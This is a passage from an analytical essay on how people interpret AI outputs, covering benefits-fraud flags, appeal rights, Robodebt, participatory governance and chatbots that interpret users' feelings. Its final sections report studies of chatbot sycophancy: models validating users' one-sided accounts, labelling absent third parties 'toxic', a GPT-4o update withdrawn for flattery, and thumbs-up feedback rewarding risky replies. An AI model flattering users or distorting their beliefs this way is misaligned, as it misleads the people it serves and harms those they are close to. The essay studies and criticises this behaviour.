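A professional duty works fairly well against invented citations because they are easy to detect and expose. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, and her opponent has every reason to do the same. She can also refuse to file a document she hasn't checked. But courts were still dealing with invented citations two years after *Mata*, so the threat of punishment doesn't stop everyone.

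The caseworker's mistakes are harder to find because nobody on the other side reads her file, and the man may not know that the software flagged him. A duty to open the file before stopping a payment would be clear enough, but a duty to "interpret flags correctly" would be nearly impossible to enforce. The duty to open the file could also protect her. If her manager told her to clear 400 flags, she could reply that her profession doesn't allow her to sign decisions she hasn't read. That would only help if her profession supported her and her employer had to listen.

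### Taking the blame for a system

Without enough time, authority and training, a duty to interpret AI outputs could simply make a person easier to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system may take the blame and so protect the system's reputation, even if she had little control over what happened.

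In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone and that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure drivers were paying attention. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charge against the company.

This is a mixed case, because she could have watched the road and didn't. The caseworker with 72 seconds a file is a clearer example. If she approves a wrong flag and a family loses its home, the log will record her name, the time and her click, but not that her manager had given her 399 other files that day. An inquiry could easily find that "a member of staff failed to follow procedure" and recommend more training.

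The EDPS suggests that when a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system let so many alerts build up before asking why the controller didn't intervene. In the benefits office, this approach would lead investigators to the person who set the caseload.

Authority gives the caseworker the control that would make it fair to hold her responsible, and protection for dissent lets her use it without risking her job. With protection alone, she can safely object, but the payment still stops. If she has authority but could lose her job for using it, she won't try to override, and the office can still say that she was always free to.

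### Comparing the instruments

The table lists several practical options for an office that wants its staff to read flags properly. I haven't found a study that compares them in the same workplace, so the table relies on the evidence above and some of my own reasoning.

| Instrument | What it helps with | How it can fail | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseload limit | Gives her time to read and ask questions | The office flags fewer claims to meet it, or staff use the time badly | Time spent on difficult files, and fraud among unflagged claims |
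| Second reader | Catches one person's mistakes | Both trust the same flag, or each leaves the work to the other | How often the two disagree before they talk |
| Practice on known errors | Teaches her where the software goes wrong | She learns to spot the exercises, or to distrust every flag | Errors caught, and correct flags wrongly rejected |
| Protected overrides | Lets her act on a doubt | Prejudice or carelessness goes unexamined | Outcomes of overrides, for each group of claimants |
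| Works-council rights | Gives staff power to negotiate over monitoring and working conditions | The council protects staff from useful checks | Whether managers can change the arrangement alone |

The caseload limit has to come first, because most of the other measures take time. If two people read all 400 files with no extra staff hours, each reading can last only 36 seconds. Using a second reader only when the first wants to stop a payment would take much less time. If that happened in 60 of the 400 cases, there would be 460 readings of about 63 seconds each. The second reader would not catch fraudulent claims that the first reader paid, but would protect families from the more harmful mistake of wrongly stopping a payment.

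The second reader should also decide without seeing the first reader's conclusion. The EDPS calls this a parallel check and says it reduces the influence of the first judgment. It says a sequential check makes it easier to reflect on and explain what the first reader did.

Airport screeners already practise on known errors. Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and the screener immediately learns whether she found or missed the item. The EDPS also cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. The benefits office could train staff on made-up claims, but these would need to include correct flags and unflagged fraud as well as false alarms, because staff who saw only false alarms would learn always to pay.

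Protecting overrides requires almost no resources. The office could ask caseworkers for a one-line reason whatever they decide, as on the redesigned screen, and promise not to discipline anyone for a reasoned decision that turned out to be wrong. The promise would be more convincing if staff could enforce it.

Works councils, elected bodies that represent employees, can help protect staff who disagree with AI outputs. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives them a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and entitles them to an outside expert when they have to assess AI. German public offices have staff councils with comparable rights under separate laws. A log of each caseworker's overrides would normally fall under these rules, so managers couldn't freely use it to single out people who disagree with the software.

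But the same log may be the best way to find a caseworker who approves everything without reading it, and the council represents caseworkers rather than claimants. A reasonable agreement might let managers see error rates for the whole office, while each caseworker's results go to her and her trainer.

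## How people affected by an output can dispute its meaning

None of these workplace measures lets the man say what his flag means, although he probably knows better than anyone in the office. He can explain both moves and the new bank account in one sentence about his marriage. Another claimant might know that she moved to be near a hospital, or that a clerk entered the same move twice. The office still has to check such explanations, which it can do only after someone has given them.

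### Six stages of a challenge

A full challenge has six stages. The office tells the man that software played a part in the decision, then explains what the software produced and what staff concluded from it. He replies. Someone who had no part in the decision reviews the case from the beginning. If the decision was wrong, the office corrects it and then fixes whatever caused the mistake, which might be the software, a form or the way staff read the flag.

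| Missing stage | What happens to the man |
|---|---|
| Notice | He thinks a caseworker doubted him, and has no reason to question the software |
| Explanation | He sends payslips, when the court letter would have settled the matter |
| Reply | The reviewer rereads the same papers and finds the same two moves |
| Fresh review | The caseworker who stopped the payment defends her own decision |
| Correction of the case | The office accepts his explanation but leaves "fraud" on his record, where the next version of the software may learn from it |
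| Correction of the system | He gets his money back, and the software flags the next person whose marriage ends |

Each stage depends on the one before, so the losses add up, and a better appeal hearing does little for people who never get that far. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the office wrongly stops payments to 100 honest households. If 80 learn about the flag, 40 of those get an explanation they can use, 20 reply, 15 get a genuinely fresh review and 12 win, the office has corrected 12 of its 100 mistakes. Perfect reviews for everyone who replies would raise that to 20. Telling all 100 about the flag and explaining it properly would raise it to 30, if the rates at the later stages stayed the same.

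The office could also wrongly conclude from its 12 lost appeals that under 2% of the 670 flags were errors.

A second reviewer can also count the flag twice if she treats the suspension her colleague ordered as separate evidence of fraud. She would do better to read the man's reply first and then ask what information her colleague had that the software lacked.

### Notice that nobody can insist on

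In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) read 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states to see what each one lets an affected person do, and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina's rules direct state agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but a clause in the same document rules out any right that a person could enforce against the state, so if an agency fails to send the notice, its superiors can object but the affected person can't.

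Gaikwad and colleagues found nothing in force in North Carolina that gave claimants an AI-specific right to learn that the state had used AI, to challenge the AI's role or to have an error corrected. The finding covers only North Carolina, which supplied 31 of the documents. The other 18 states supplied one report each, and the researchers say their collection isn't a census.

People who claim public assistance there have an ordinary right of appeal, first to a county hearing, then to a state hearing and the courts. They can also see their case file. These rights protect them, and may be enough when the mistake is visible in the file. But someone who doesn't know that software flagged her has little reason to ask how often its flags are wrong.

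A requirement to give notice can also disappear quickly if it rests on executive policy. A 2024 memorandum required US federal agencies to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal for some uses of AI. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. A statute takes longer to pass but is harder to withdraw. Colorado's new law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives consumers notice, correction and human review, although only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

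Australia will require a more general kind of notice. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. They must list the kinds of personal information the computer programs use, the kinds of decision that programs make alone, and the kinds for which a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. The duty applies where a decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, including access to financial assistance.

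This duty also covers decisions that software only helps to make, so an office can't avoid it by adding a reviewer who clicks through the flags. In this respect it is broader than the European rule on solely automated decisions. It may also apply to informal uses of AI. The Australian regulator considers that an employer that lets managers draft performance assessments with a chatbot has arranged for a program to take part in the resulting promotion decisions.

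But a privacy policy describes kinds of decision, so the man could learn from it that the office runs software on claims like his and still not know that the software had flagged him. The regulator's consultation paper suggests that organisations should link particular information to particular decisions and present it so that people can challenge those decisions. Even a policy written to that standard wouldn't give him a right to an explanation or a review.

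Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, call transparency meaningful only if it connects to people's own lives and to something they can do. By that definition, a notice's value depends heavily on the later stages. A letter that says "we use AI to help prevent fraud" would meet many duties to inform but would not help the man.

### What an explanation has to contain

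An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the explanation a customer can ask for must enable them to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

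datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, quotes the central passage, under which a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A brochure about credit scoring in general would therefore fall short. So would a mathematical formula, which the judges thought too hard for most people to use. They suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

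That suggestion would work well for the man. If the software flags every claim above 60, the office could tell him that neither the moves alone (40 points) nor the new bank account alone (42) would have triggered the flag. He would then know which facts to explain. He might also find that the software had counted one move twice.

Companies often object that such details are trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must show the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. The company can't settle the question itself, but a claimant who needs rent money this month can't wait long for the answer. A benefits office worries instead that detailed explanations would teach people how to avoid flags. That is a better reason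 to keep some rules unpublished than to refuse to tell one man which facts counted against him.

The ruling leaves two gaps. It applies to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so if the caseworker really did review the file, the office can argue that the man isn't entitled to this explanation. It also covers only how the score of 82 came about, and he might accept the score but deny that it justified stopping his money.

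Article 86 of the AI Act helps with both. It covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it can apply when a person made the decision. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The caseworker's interpretation is part of that role, so an honest answer would show whether she treated the flag as a reason to open the file or to stop the payment.

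The office might instead reply that "the system supported the caseworker's assessment", and courts have not yet settled how much detail is enough. Article 86 also gives the man no right to a reply or a new review, so he would have to look for those rights in ordinary benefits law. EU and national law can make exceptions to the article, and fraud control is an obvious area for one.

It is also unclear when he can start using Article 86. The article is outside the chapter whose duties the Digital Omnibus postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk appear to have been postponed. The deployer's separate duty under Article 26 to tell people that it is using such a system on them appears to have been postponed too. He may have to wait until December 2027 for both.

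### A fuller set of rights for platform workers

Drivers and couriers who work through apps in the European Union are due to get a fuller set of protections under the Platform Work Directive. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) has separate articles on transparency, human oversight, human review and consultation.

Platforms must tell workers in writing about automated systems by their first working day and before changes that affect their working conditions, according to The National Law Review. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision made or supported by an automated system, and can discuss it with a contact person at the platform. A human must make any decision to suspend an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must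 reply with reasons within two weeks.

If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can include changing or withdrawing the system. This last duty is unusual because one person's complaint can lead to a change in the software. Its weakness is that it applies only when rights were infringed. A platform that mistook a road closure for a fraudulent detour might admit the mistake but deny infringing anyone's rights.

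Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to an EUobserver count reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws that covered parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour law.

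The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into law. The European Commission can take late countries to court, but that is slow. In the meantime, a courier in Berlin whose app wrongly suspends her has to rely on the GDPR and German law.

### How Robodebt ignored people's explanations

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the agency corrected some cases but left the system unchanged. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Her average is A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that removes 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above A$100, the scheme would calculate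 an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights in which she claimed benefits, and the agency would demand A$2,600.

The scheme misinterpreted a correct tax figure. A gap between a person's average income and the income they reported can mean they had undeclared work, or only that they worked for part of the year. The gap was a reasonable basis for asking the person about it, but the scheme treated it as proof of debt unless they could show otherwise.

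Recipients usually knew why the figures differed, and many tried to explain. But they had to prove their explanations with payslips or bank statements that could be several years old, and some of the employers had closed. Early letters didn't give the number of the scheme's helpline.

Some people took their cases to a tribunal and won. From early 2017, tribunal members ruled that an average alone didn't prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher authority, but the government department responsible for the scheme didn't appeal, and it kept using averages on everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at this level, so other recipients couldn't easily cite them. Five of the six stages had worked for the people who won, but the failure at the remaining stage affected hundreds of thousands of people.

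In November 2019, the government conceded that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful, in a test case that a legal aid office brought for her. It stopped relying on averages alone, and in 2020 it promised refunds. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, against about 433,000 people. In July 2023, a royal commission recommended, among other things, plain explanations of automated decisions, a clear route to review, and publication of important first-level tribunal rulings on benefits. A new tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

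Under Australia's new disclosure duty, the agency would have had to mention a scheme like this in its privacy policy. That probably wouldn't have exposed the averaging, because the duty requires agencies to disclose the kinds of information used and decisions made, but not the method. Publishing the tribunal's first few rulings would have done more to expose it.

### Who can afford to object

Making individuals challenge outputs also puts the work on the person the mistake has just hurt. Gilman's *Democratizing AI* describes Joe Clark, who lost his food service job during the pandemic and applied for unemployment insurance. He had to upload identity documents to a website that didn't work fully on a smartphone, his only way of getting online. The instructions were confusing, and the agency had no staff to help him. A right to reply through that website would have helped him little.

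A rough calculation shows why people with good cases give up. Let $w$ be the claimant's own estimate of his chance of winning, $B$ the money at stake and $c$ what the challenge costs him in lost pay, travel and worry. On money alone, he will challenge the decision only if

$$wB>c$$

If a man has €600 at stake and a challenge would cost him two days' pay, or €160, the challenge is worthwhile at a 70% chance of winning but not at 20%. If he has had no explanation, he may well guess 20%, because he assumes the office knows something bad about him. Losing two days' pay is also harder on a family without savings, because they may have to leave a bill unpaid.

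The same inequality means that nobody challenges small errors. If the software wrongly takes €40 from each of 1,000 households, the total is €40,000, but no household has a financial reason to spend €160 to recover €40.

People who win a dispute may also have lost income in the meantime, which being cleared doesn't restore. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas, where an algorithm had deactivated nearly a third of respondents. Companies later cleared nearly half of those workers, who had lost access to the work while they waited. The survey covers only one American state, and people who have had trouble with an app may be more willing to answer questions about it.

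An office can take on much of this burden itself. It could keep paying until the review is over, so that the office bears the cost of any delay instead of the family. Some of that money would go to people who are committing fraud, but most of it wouldn't, because 490 of the 670 flagged households are honest. The office could also accept replies by telephone and fetch the tenancy records itself. When one person wins, it could search for everyone else whose payment it stopped for the same reason, including those who never replied.

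### Deciding together what an output can show

That last measure already treats the mistake as shared. Collective participation goes further by letting affected people discuss what an output can show before anyone acts on it.

Gilman bases her case for public participation mainly on environmental law, where American agencies have had to invite public comment on major projects for decades. In the studies she cites, participation was associated, on average, with better and more legitimate decisions, and some agencies dropped unpopular projects. The comparison has limits, because neighbours can see where a motorway would go, but few people can picture how a fraud score will affect them. Gilman therefore wants communities to have technical advisers, and agencies to budget for childcare, transport and meetings outside working hours. Without that help, hearings tend to attract people with more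 money and time.

Groups can also see patterns that a single person can't. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe Turkopticon, a website for people who did small jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The platform gave these workers no way to compare notes about the people who hired them. On Turkopticon they could share reviews and learn when a rejection had more to do with the employer than with their work. Benefits claimants are similarly isolated. If the software flagged ten people after a divorce, each might think it was bad luck until they met the others.

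Worker representatives can dispute an interpretation on behalf of all affected workers at once. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a court ruling in Bologna on a Deliveroo system that penalised riders for missing shifts, even when they were ill or on strike, in effect treating every absence as unreliability. Italian unions brought the case, so no individual rider had to risk losing shifts by suing. Under the Platform Work Directive, platforms will have to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems, and larger platforms will normally have to pay for an expert to advise the representatives.

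In *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”*, Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) object to having a single official interpret outputs. They argue that people close to a harm tend to notice it first, and that institutions often don't believe them until it has spread. Their project in Austin, Texas, brought together about 409 residents at five meetings in 2025 and 2026. The organisers published briefs which, by their own account, informed the city's policy recommendations. They don't identify a system that the city changed or abandoned as a result, and nobody independent seems to have evaluated the project.

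### Input that agencies record without following

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that such projects fail in a predictable way, which they call the legibility trap. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, it chooses the categories for its records before hearing from anyone, and the strongest objections don't fit those categories. Suppose the benefits office consults claimants with a form that asks whether its letters are clear. One claimant writes, "Moving house isn't evidence of anything, so stop using it." Staff file this under "concerns about data", and the office counts her as a participant in its annual report.

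Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents about three American cases. In Allegheny County, officials recorded six community meetings about the child welfare tool, which the county cited as a sign that it took engagement seriously. The documents identify staff, service providers, advocates, foundations and a judge as participants, but no families whom the tool would score. Parents had told researchers elsewhere that the tool treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting, and no official document addresses that objection.

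At a Detroit council meeting in September 2020, the community organiser Tawana Petty objected that the city was using racially biased facial recognition on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councillor who voted to extend the contract said that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena think this response treated Petty's claim of injustice as a preference to weigh against the victims' preference. The council later passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a vote before the city uses new surveillance technology, but it exempts emergencies and lets the police define what an emergency is.

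Official documents are better evidence of what agencies chose to record than of who attended or what changed an official's mind, so the absence of families from Allegheny's records doesn't prove that none attended. The argument also needs a way to separate ignoring people from disagreeing with them. Detroit's councillors were elected and could legitimately decide that catching offenders mattered more. A fair test might be whether anyone answered Petty's point. Pandey and Saxena similarly recommend that agencies publish dissent, including demands not to use a system, and treat a failure to respond as a fault they must correct.

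### Making participation binding

Their third case, Oakland in California, went better. Police there need the city council's approval to acquire surveillance technology, and the council must first consider advice from a Privacy Advisory Commission. Pandey and Saxena attribute the better result to four conditions, which a benefits office could adapt for a panel that decides what conclusions may be drawn from its fraud scores.

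| Condition | Oakland | An invented benefits panel |
|---|---|---|
| A power to refuse, fixed in advance | No purchase without a council vote after the commission's review | Staff can't suspend a payment on grounds the panel has ruled out |
| Independence | The commission is outside the police department | The office's director can't appoint or dismiss members |
| Burden of proof on the institution | The council must find that benefits outweigh costs and that civil rights are safe | The office must show from its own files that a ground separates fraud from hardship |
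| Continuing accountability | Annual reports | Annual figures for suspensions, appeals and households wrongly cut off |

Oakland's commission only advises the city council, which makes the decisions. The commission has also had trouble getting information. A lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents it had requested, and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue them. The unions behind the Bologna case had their own lawyers and money, which may matter as much as what an ordinance says.

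A panel with real power could decide how much worse it is to cut off an honest household than to pay a fraudulent claim. If it judged the first harm nine times as bad, staff could stop a payment only when the chance of fraud was above 90%, so a flag could never be enough by itself. The panel could also rule that two moves in a year justify only a telephone call.

Claimants and the finance department both have an interest in the answer, so a mixed panel of claimants, caseworkers, taxpayers and a statistician would be easier to defend than letting either group decide alone. Elected politicians could keep the power to overrule the panel, provided they had to do so in public and give reasons.

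Individual challenges would still be necessary, because a panel can't decide whether a particular man is telling the truth. But if the panel had ruled out suspensions based on a flag alone, the caseworker would have called him before suspending anything, and he wouldn't have needed to appeal.

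## Chatbots that interpret a user's own feelings and situation

The man can appeal against the office's interpretation of his flag, but nobody reviews how he interprets his own situation. Suppose that during the fortnight on his brother's sofa, his brother asks him to find somewhere else to stay by Friday. That night the man tells a chatbot about this and says his brother must be sick of him. The chatbot replies that he needed support at one of the hardest times of his life, and that his brother put his own comfort first. The man moves out on Thursday and stops answering his brother's calls.

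The man reads the output himself and bears the consequences, with no institution making any decision. His brother also bears them but wasn't in the conversation, and may have had a reason he was too embarrassed to give, such as a warning from his landlord. The chatbot has only the man's account, whereas a caseworker can at least check a flag against a file.

### How one reading settles

People's first interpretation of something that hurt them is often provisional. *Interpretive Authority*, an essay on AI governance, argues that friction with other people helps keep it provisional, because friends hesitate, disagree or see the matter differently. A chatbot can remove much of that friction. Suppose a man guesses that someone who hurt him "put his own comfort first". The chatbot puts the guess into better words than his own, fits each new detail into it, and does the same the next night. People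 tend to over-trust fluent text, and by the fourth night the man may feel he has always known that his guess was true.

He may also mistake agreement for evidence. Suppose he starts out thinking it equally likely that his brother is sick of him or has some other reason. If he treats each of three agreeing replies as doubling the odds that his brother is sick of him, he ends up at 8 to 1, or about 89%. But the chatbot's replies are based only on what he told it, and it would probably have been just as likely to agree if he had been wrong, so the replies should hardly have changed his estimate.

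A chatbot's interpretation can limit how a user understands his own feelings even when it is true. "It sounds as if you felt rejected" may be accurate and still keep him from noticing that he also felt ashamed. The interpretation doesn't have to flatter him either. If a chatbot told him every night that he was really angry with his wife, it would be contradicting him, but he could come to believe it just as firmly.

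The essay uses "interpretive authority" to mean control over the meaning of one's own inner states. Its concern is that a chatbot can gain this control without anyone asking for it or agreeing to it. The man is always free to disagree, but he finds it harder and harder to think of other explanations.

The essay presents no data, though two studies of other material lend it some support. In *Reimagining Personal Data* (2025), people looked at images an AI had generated from their personal data, and some took these as a more objective view of themselves. When an image matched what they already felt, they often treated the feeling as confirmed, while a mismatch made them think again. Offering several interpretations may not prevent this. In a randomised experiment on poetry, *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), 42.1% of participants who could open three AI interpretations opened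 only one, and another 12.3% opened two.

### Affective sovereignty and its measure

The researcher Ryan Sangbaek Kim proposed a principle called affective sovereignty, under which people remain the final interpreters of their own emotions. In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, he traces the principle to the experience of a job candidate. A system had scored her video interview as low in enthusiasm. She told him she had been nervous and that restraint was a sign of respect in her culture, but she had no way to contest the score.

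Kim wanted to build the principle into a system's design. His framework gives the system three kinds of cost to minimise. In simplified form, with $\lambda$ and $\mu$ as weights:

$$\text{cost}=\text{prediction error}+\lambda\,(\text{contradicting the user})+\mu\,(\text{manipulating the user})$$

When the system is unsure how a user feels or what his situation is, it should ask him instead of asserting an interpretation. For example, if asserting an interpretation he would reject is ten times as bad as asking him, the system should ask whenever there is more than a 10% chance that he would reject it.

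The main measure is the Interpretive Override Score, which records how often the system contradicts the user's own report. For example, an override occurs if a user says he is tired and the system labels him anxious. In simulations, Kim's safeguards reduced the score from 32.4% to 14.1%. They also reduced a second measure, how often the system repeated a mistake after a correction, from 36.4% to 13.2%.

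These were computer simulations with no human users. Kim planned a study with 48 people but had not yet run it when he published the results, and his July 2026 update lists other studies instead. The safeguards made the system hand about 70% of decisions back to the user. Kim regards this as respect for the user, but it makes the fall in the score harder to interpret. If the score is a share of all decisions, and the original system never deferred, then deferring at random in 70% of cases would have cut the score to about 9.7%, which is lower than 14.1%. The fall is more impressive if the score covers only the readings that the system still asserted.

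A bigger problem is that a chatbot can get a perfect score by agreeing with everything. The reply about the brother's comfort didn't contradict anything the man had said. Kim accepts a version of this objection in *When Good Design Becomes the Problem*. He says his framework has to account for responses that never count as overrides but narrow a person's interpretations through repetition. One could test for this by asking users to list possible explanations for an event before and after several conversations and checking whether the lists get shorter.

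### Whether a better system could earn the last word

Inoshita (2026) objects in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that Kim grounds the principle in ethics and doesn't explain why an increasingly accurate system couldn't take over the authority. He tries to derive the principle from the limits of measurement instead.

Suppose 100 people read the man's message, and 55 say he was hurt while 45 say he was ashamed. Asking 1,000 more would measure the split more precisely without removing it. Software could learn to predict the most common label, "hurt", very reliably, but its confidence would only mean that it predicts labels well. Inoshita adds the premise that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about something the system can't recover even in principle. Someone with a scale marked in whole grams shouldn't use it to settle a difference of half a gram. Since the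 man has the best access to his own history and goals, he has the final say by default.

The inference from the readers' disagreement to the man's own feelings is weak. Their disagreement shows that his message is ambiguous, but he might know exactly what he felt. The readers might also agree if they had more context, and a chatbot he had confided in for months would have far more context than they do. Inoshita's conclusion is modest enough to survive some of these objections. He claims only that the man has procedural authority, meaning that the man gets to settle the question and is responsible for how he settles it, not that the man will be right. Inoshita also allows a system some limited authority where a feeling isn't really ambiguous.

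However, the argument covers only the man's own feelings. He has no special authority on whether his brother was sick of him, because that is a fact about his brother.

### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions. Where beliefs were at risk, the distortion was most often about what a third party thought or felt, and most often arose because Claude validated what the user already believed. In some conversations, Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account.

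Severe risks of distorted belief appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048%. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% for software development. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me".

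The 0.048% figure is probably too low, because people who later regret following a chatbot's advice seldom return to say so. The classification is also fairly rough. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

These conversations can't show what the users would have believed without a chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other (2026)* has the same limitation. It describes accounts in which vivid roleplay with companion chatbots affected how users understood themselves, and in which some users had trouble remembering whether an exchange was with a chatbot or a person.

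### Evidence from controlled trials

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real past conflict with either a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed what they had done, or one that didn't. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher than the others on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better and trusted it more.

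The effects were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people read about an invented conflict and answered as if they were the person in it. Their sense of being in the right differed by two points between the two chatbots. But in this experiment the comparison chatbot gave the human consensus view that the person was wrong, so the difference combines the effects of affirmation and correction. Both experiments measured intentions rather than actual apologies. In the live experiment, nobody had independently established who was right, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

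*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. People in the sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those in the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

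Many of the other results were null. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, felt no less understood by them, and were no less intellectually humble. They also didn't rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less.

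This last result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings, though the two seem to conflict. The man can become surer that he did nothing wrong without thinking any worse of his brother. The choice of comparison may also matter, since a neutral chatbot doesn't push back. Together, the trials suggest that a sycophantic chatbot can easily change how people feel about a particular quarrel, but they give little evidence that a few weeks of use changes how people see themselves.

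People act on what chatbots tell them. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of a control group who had talked about hobbies, which suggests that some of the advice counted in the first figure was trivial or obvious. The personal advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with the conversations about hobbies.

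It isn't clear that a chatbot needs much information about someone to have these effects. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations, some used one with a profile of them from a survey, and the rest used one with no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of repeated use from that of taking part in a five-day study. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops chatbots.

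### Rules that reach a private conversation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

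A companion app that played on a lonely user's fears to make her cut off her family might well meet that test. The man's chatbot almost certainly wouldn't, because he asked for its view, the view was plausible, and a few weeks without speaking to his brother may not count as significant harm. The ban is also poorly suited to the average effects in the trials. Half a point less willingness to apologise could do a great deal of damage across millions of users, without anyone being able to identify a person it seriously harmed.

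The Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI applies to many more conversations but has less effect in each. Luettgau and colleagues clearly told participants that their advice came from a language model and should be treated with caution, and most followed the advice anyway. The Act also restricts emotion recognition, but *Interpretive Authority* points out that these restrictions mainly concern faces, voices and bodily signals. They barely apply to a chatbot that infers a user's mood from typed words.

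China has gone further, with rules on human-like AI services that have been in force since July 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft would have made providers remind users that they were talking to an AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and watch for signs of dependence. It would also have required a person to take over when a user talked about suicide. These provisions address repeated use, which the European rules largely ignore. But a provider can detect dependence only by interpreting the user's emotional state, sometimes contradicting what the user says about it, so such a rule requires some of the overrides that Kim wants to discourage.

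The rules that developers publish for their own models most directly address what chatbots say. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not be sycophantic, and under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. These rules cover ordinary conversations that no law would treat as harmful, but users can't enforce them, and commercial incentives can work against them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much, although the Model Spec already warned against this. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues found the same pressure in Claude's feedback data, where conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

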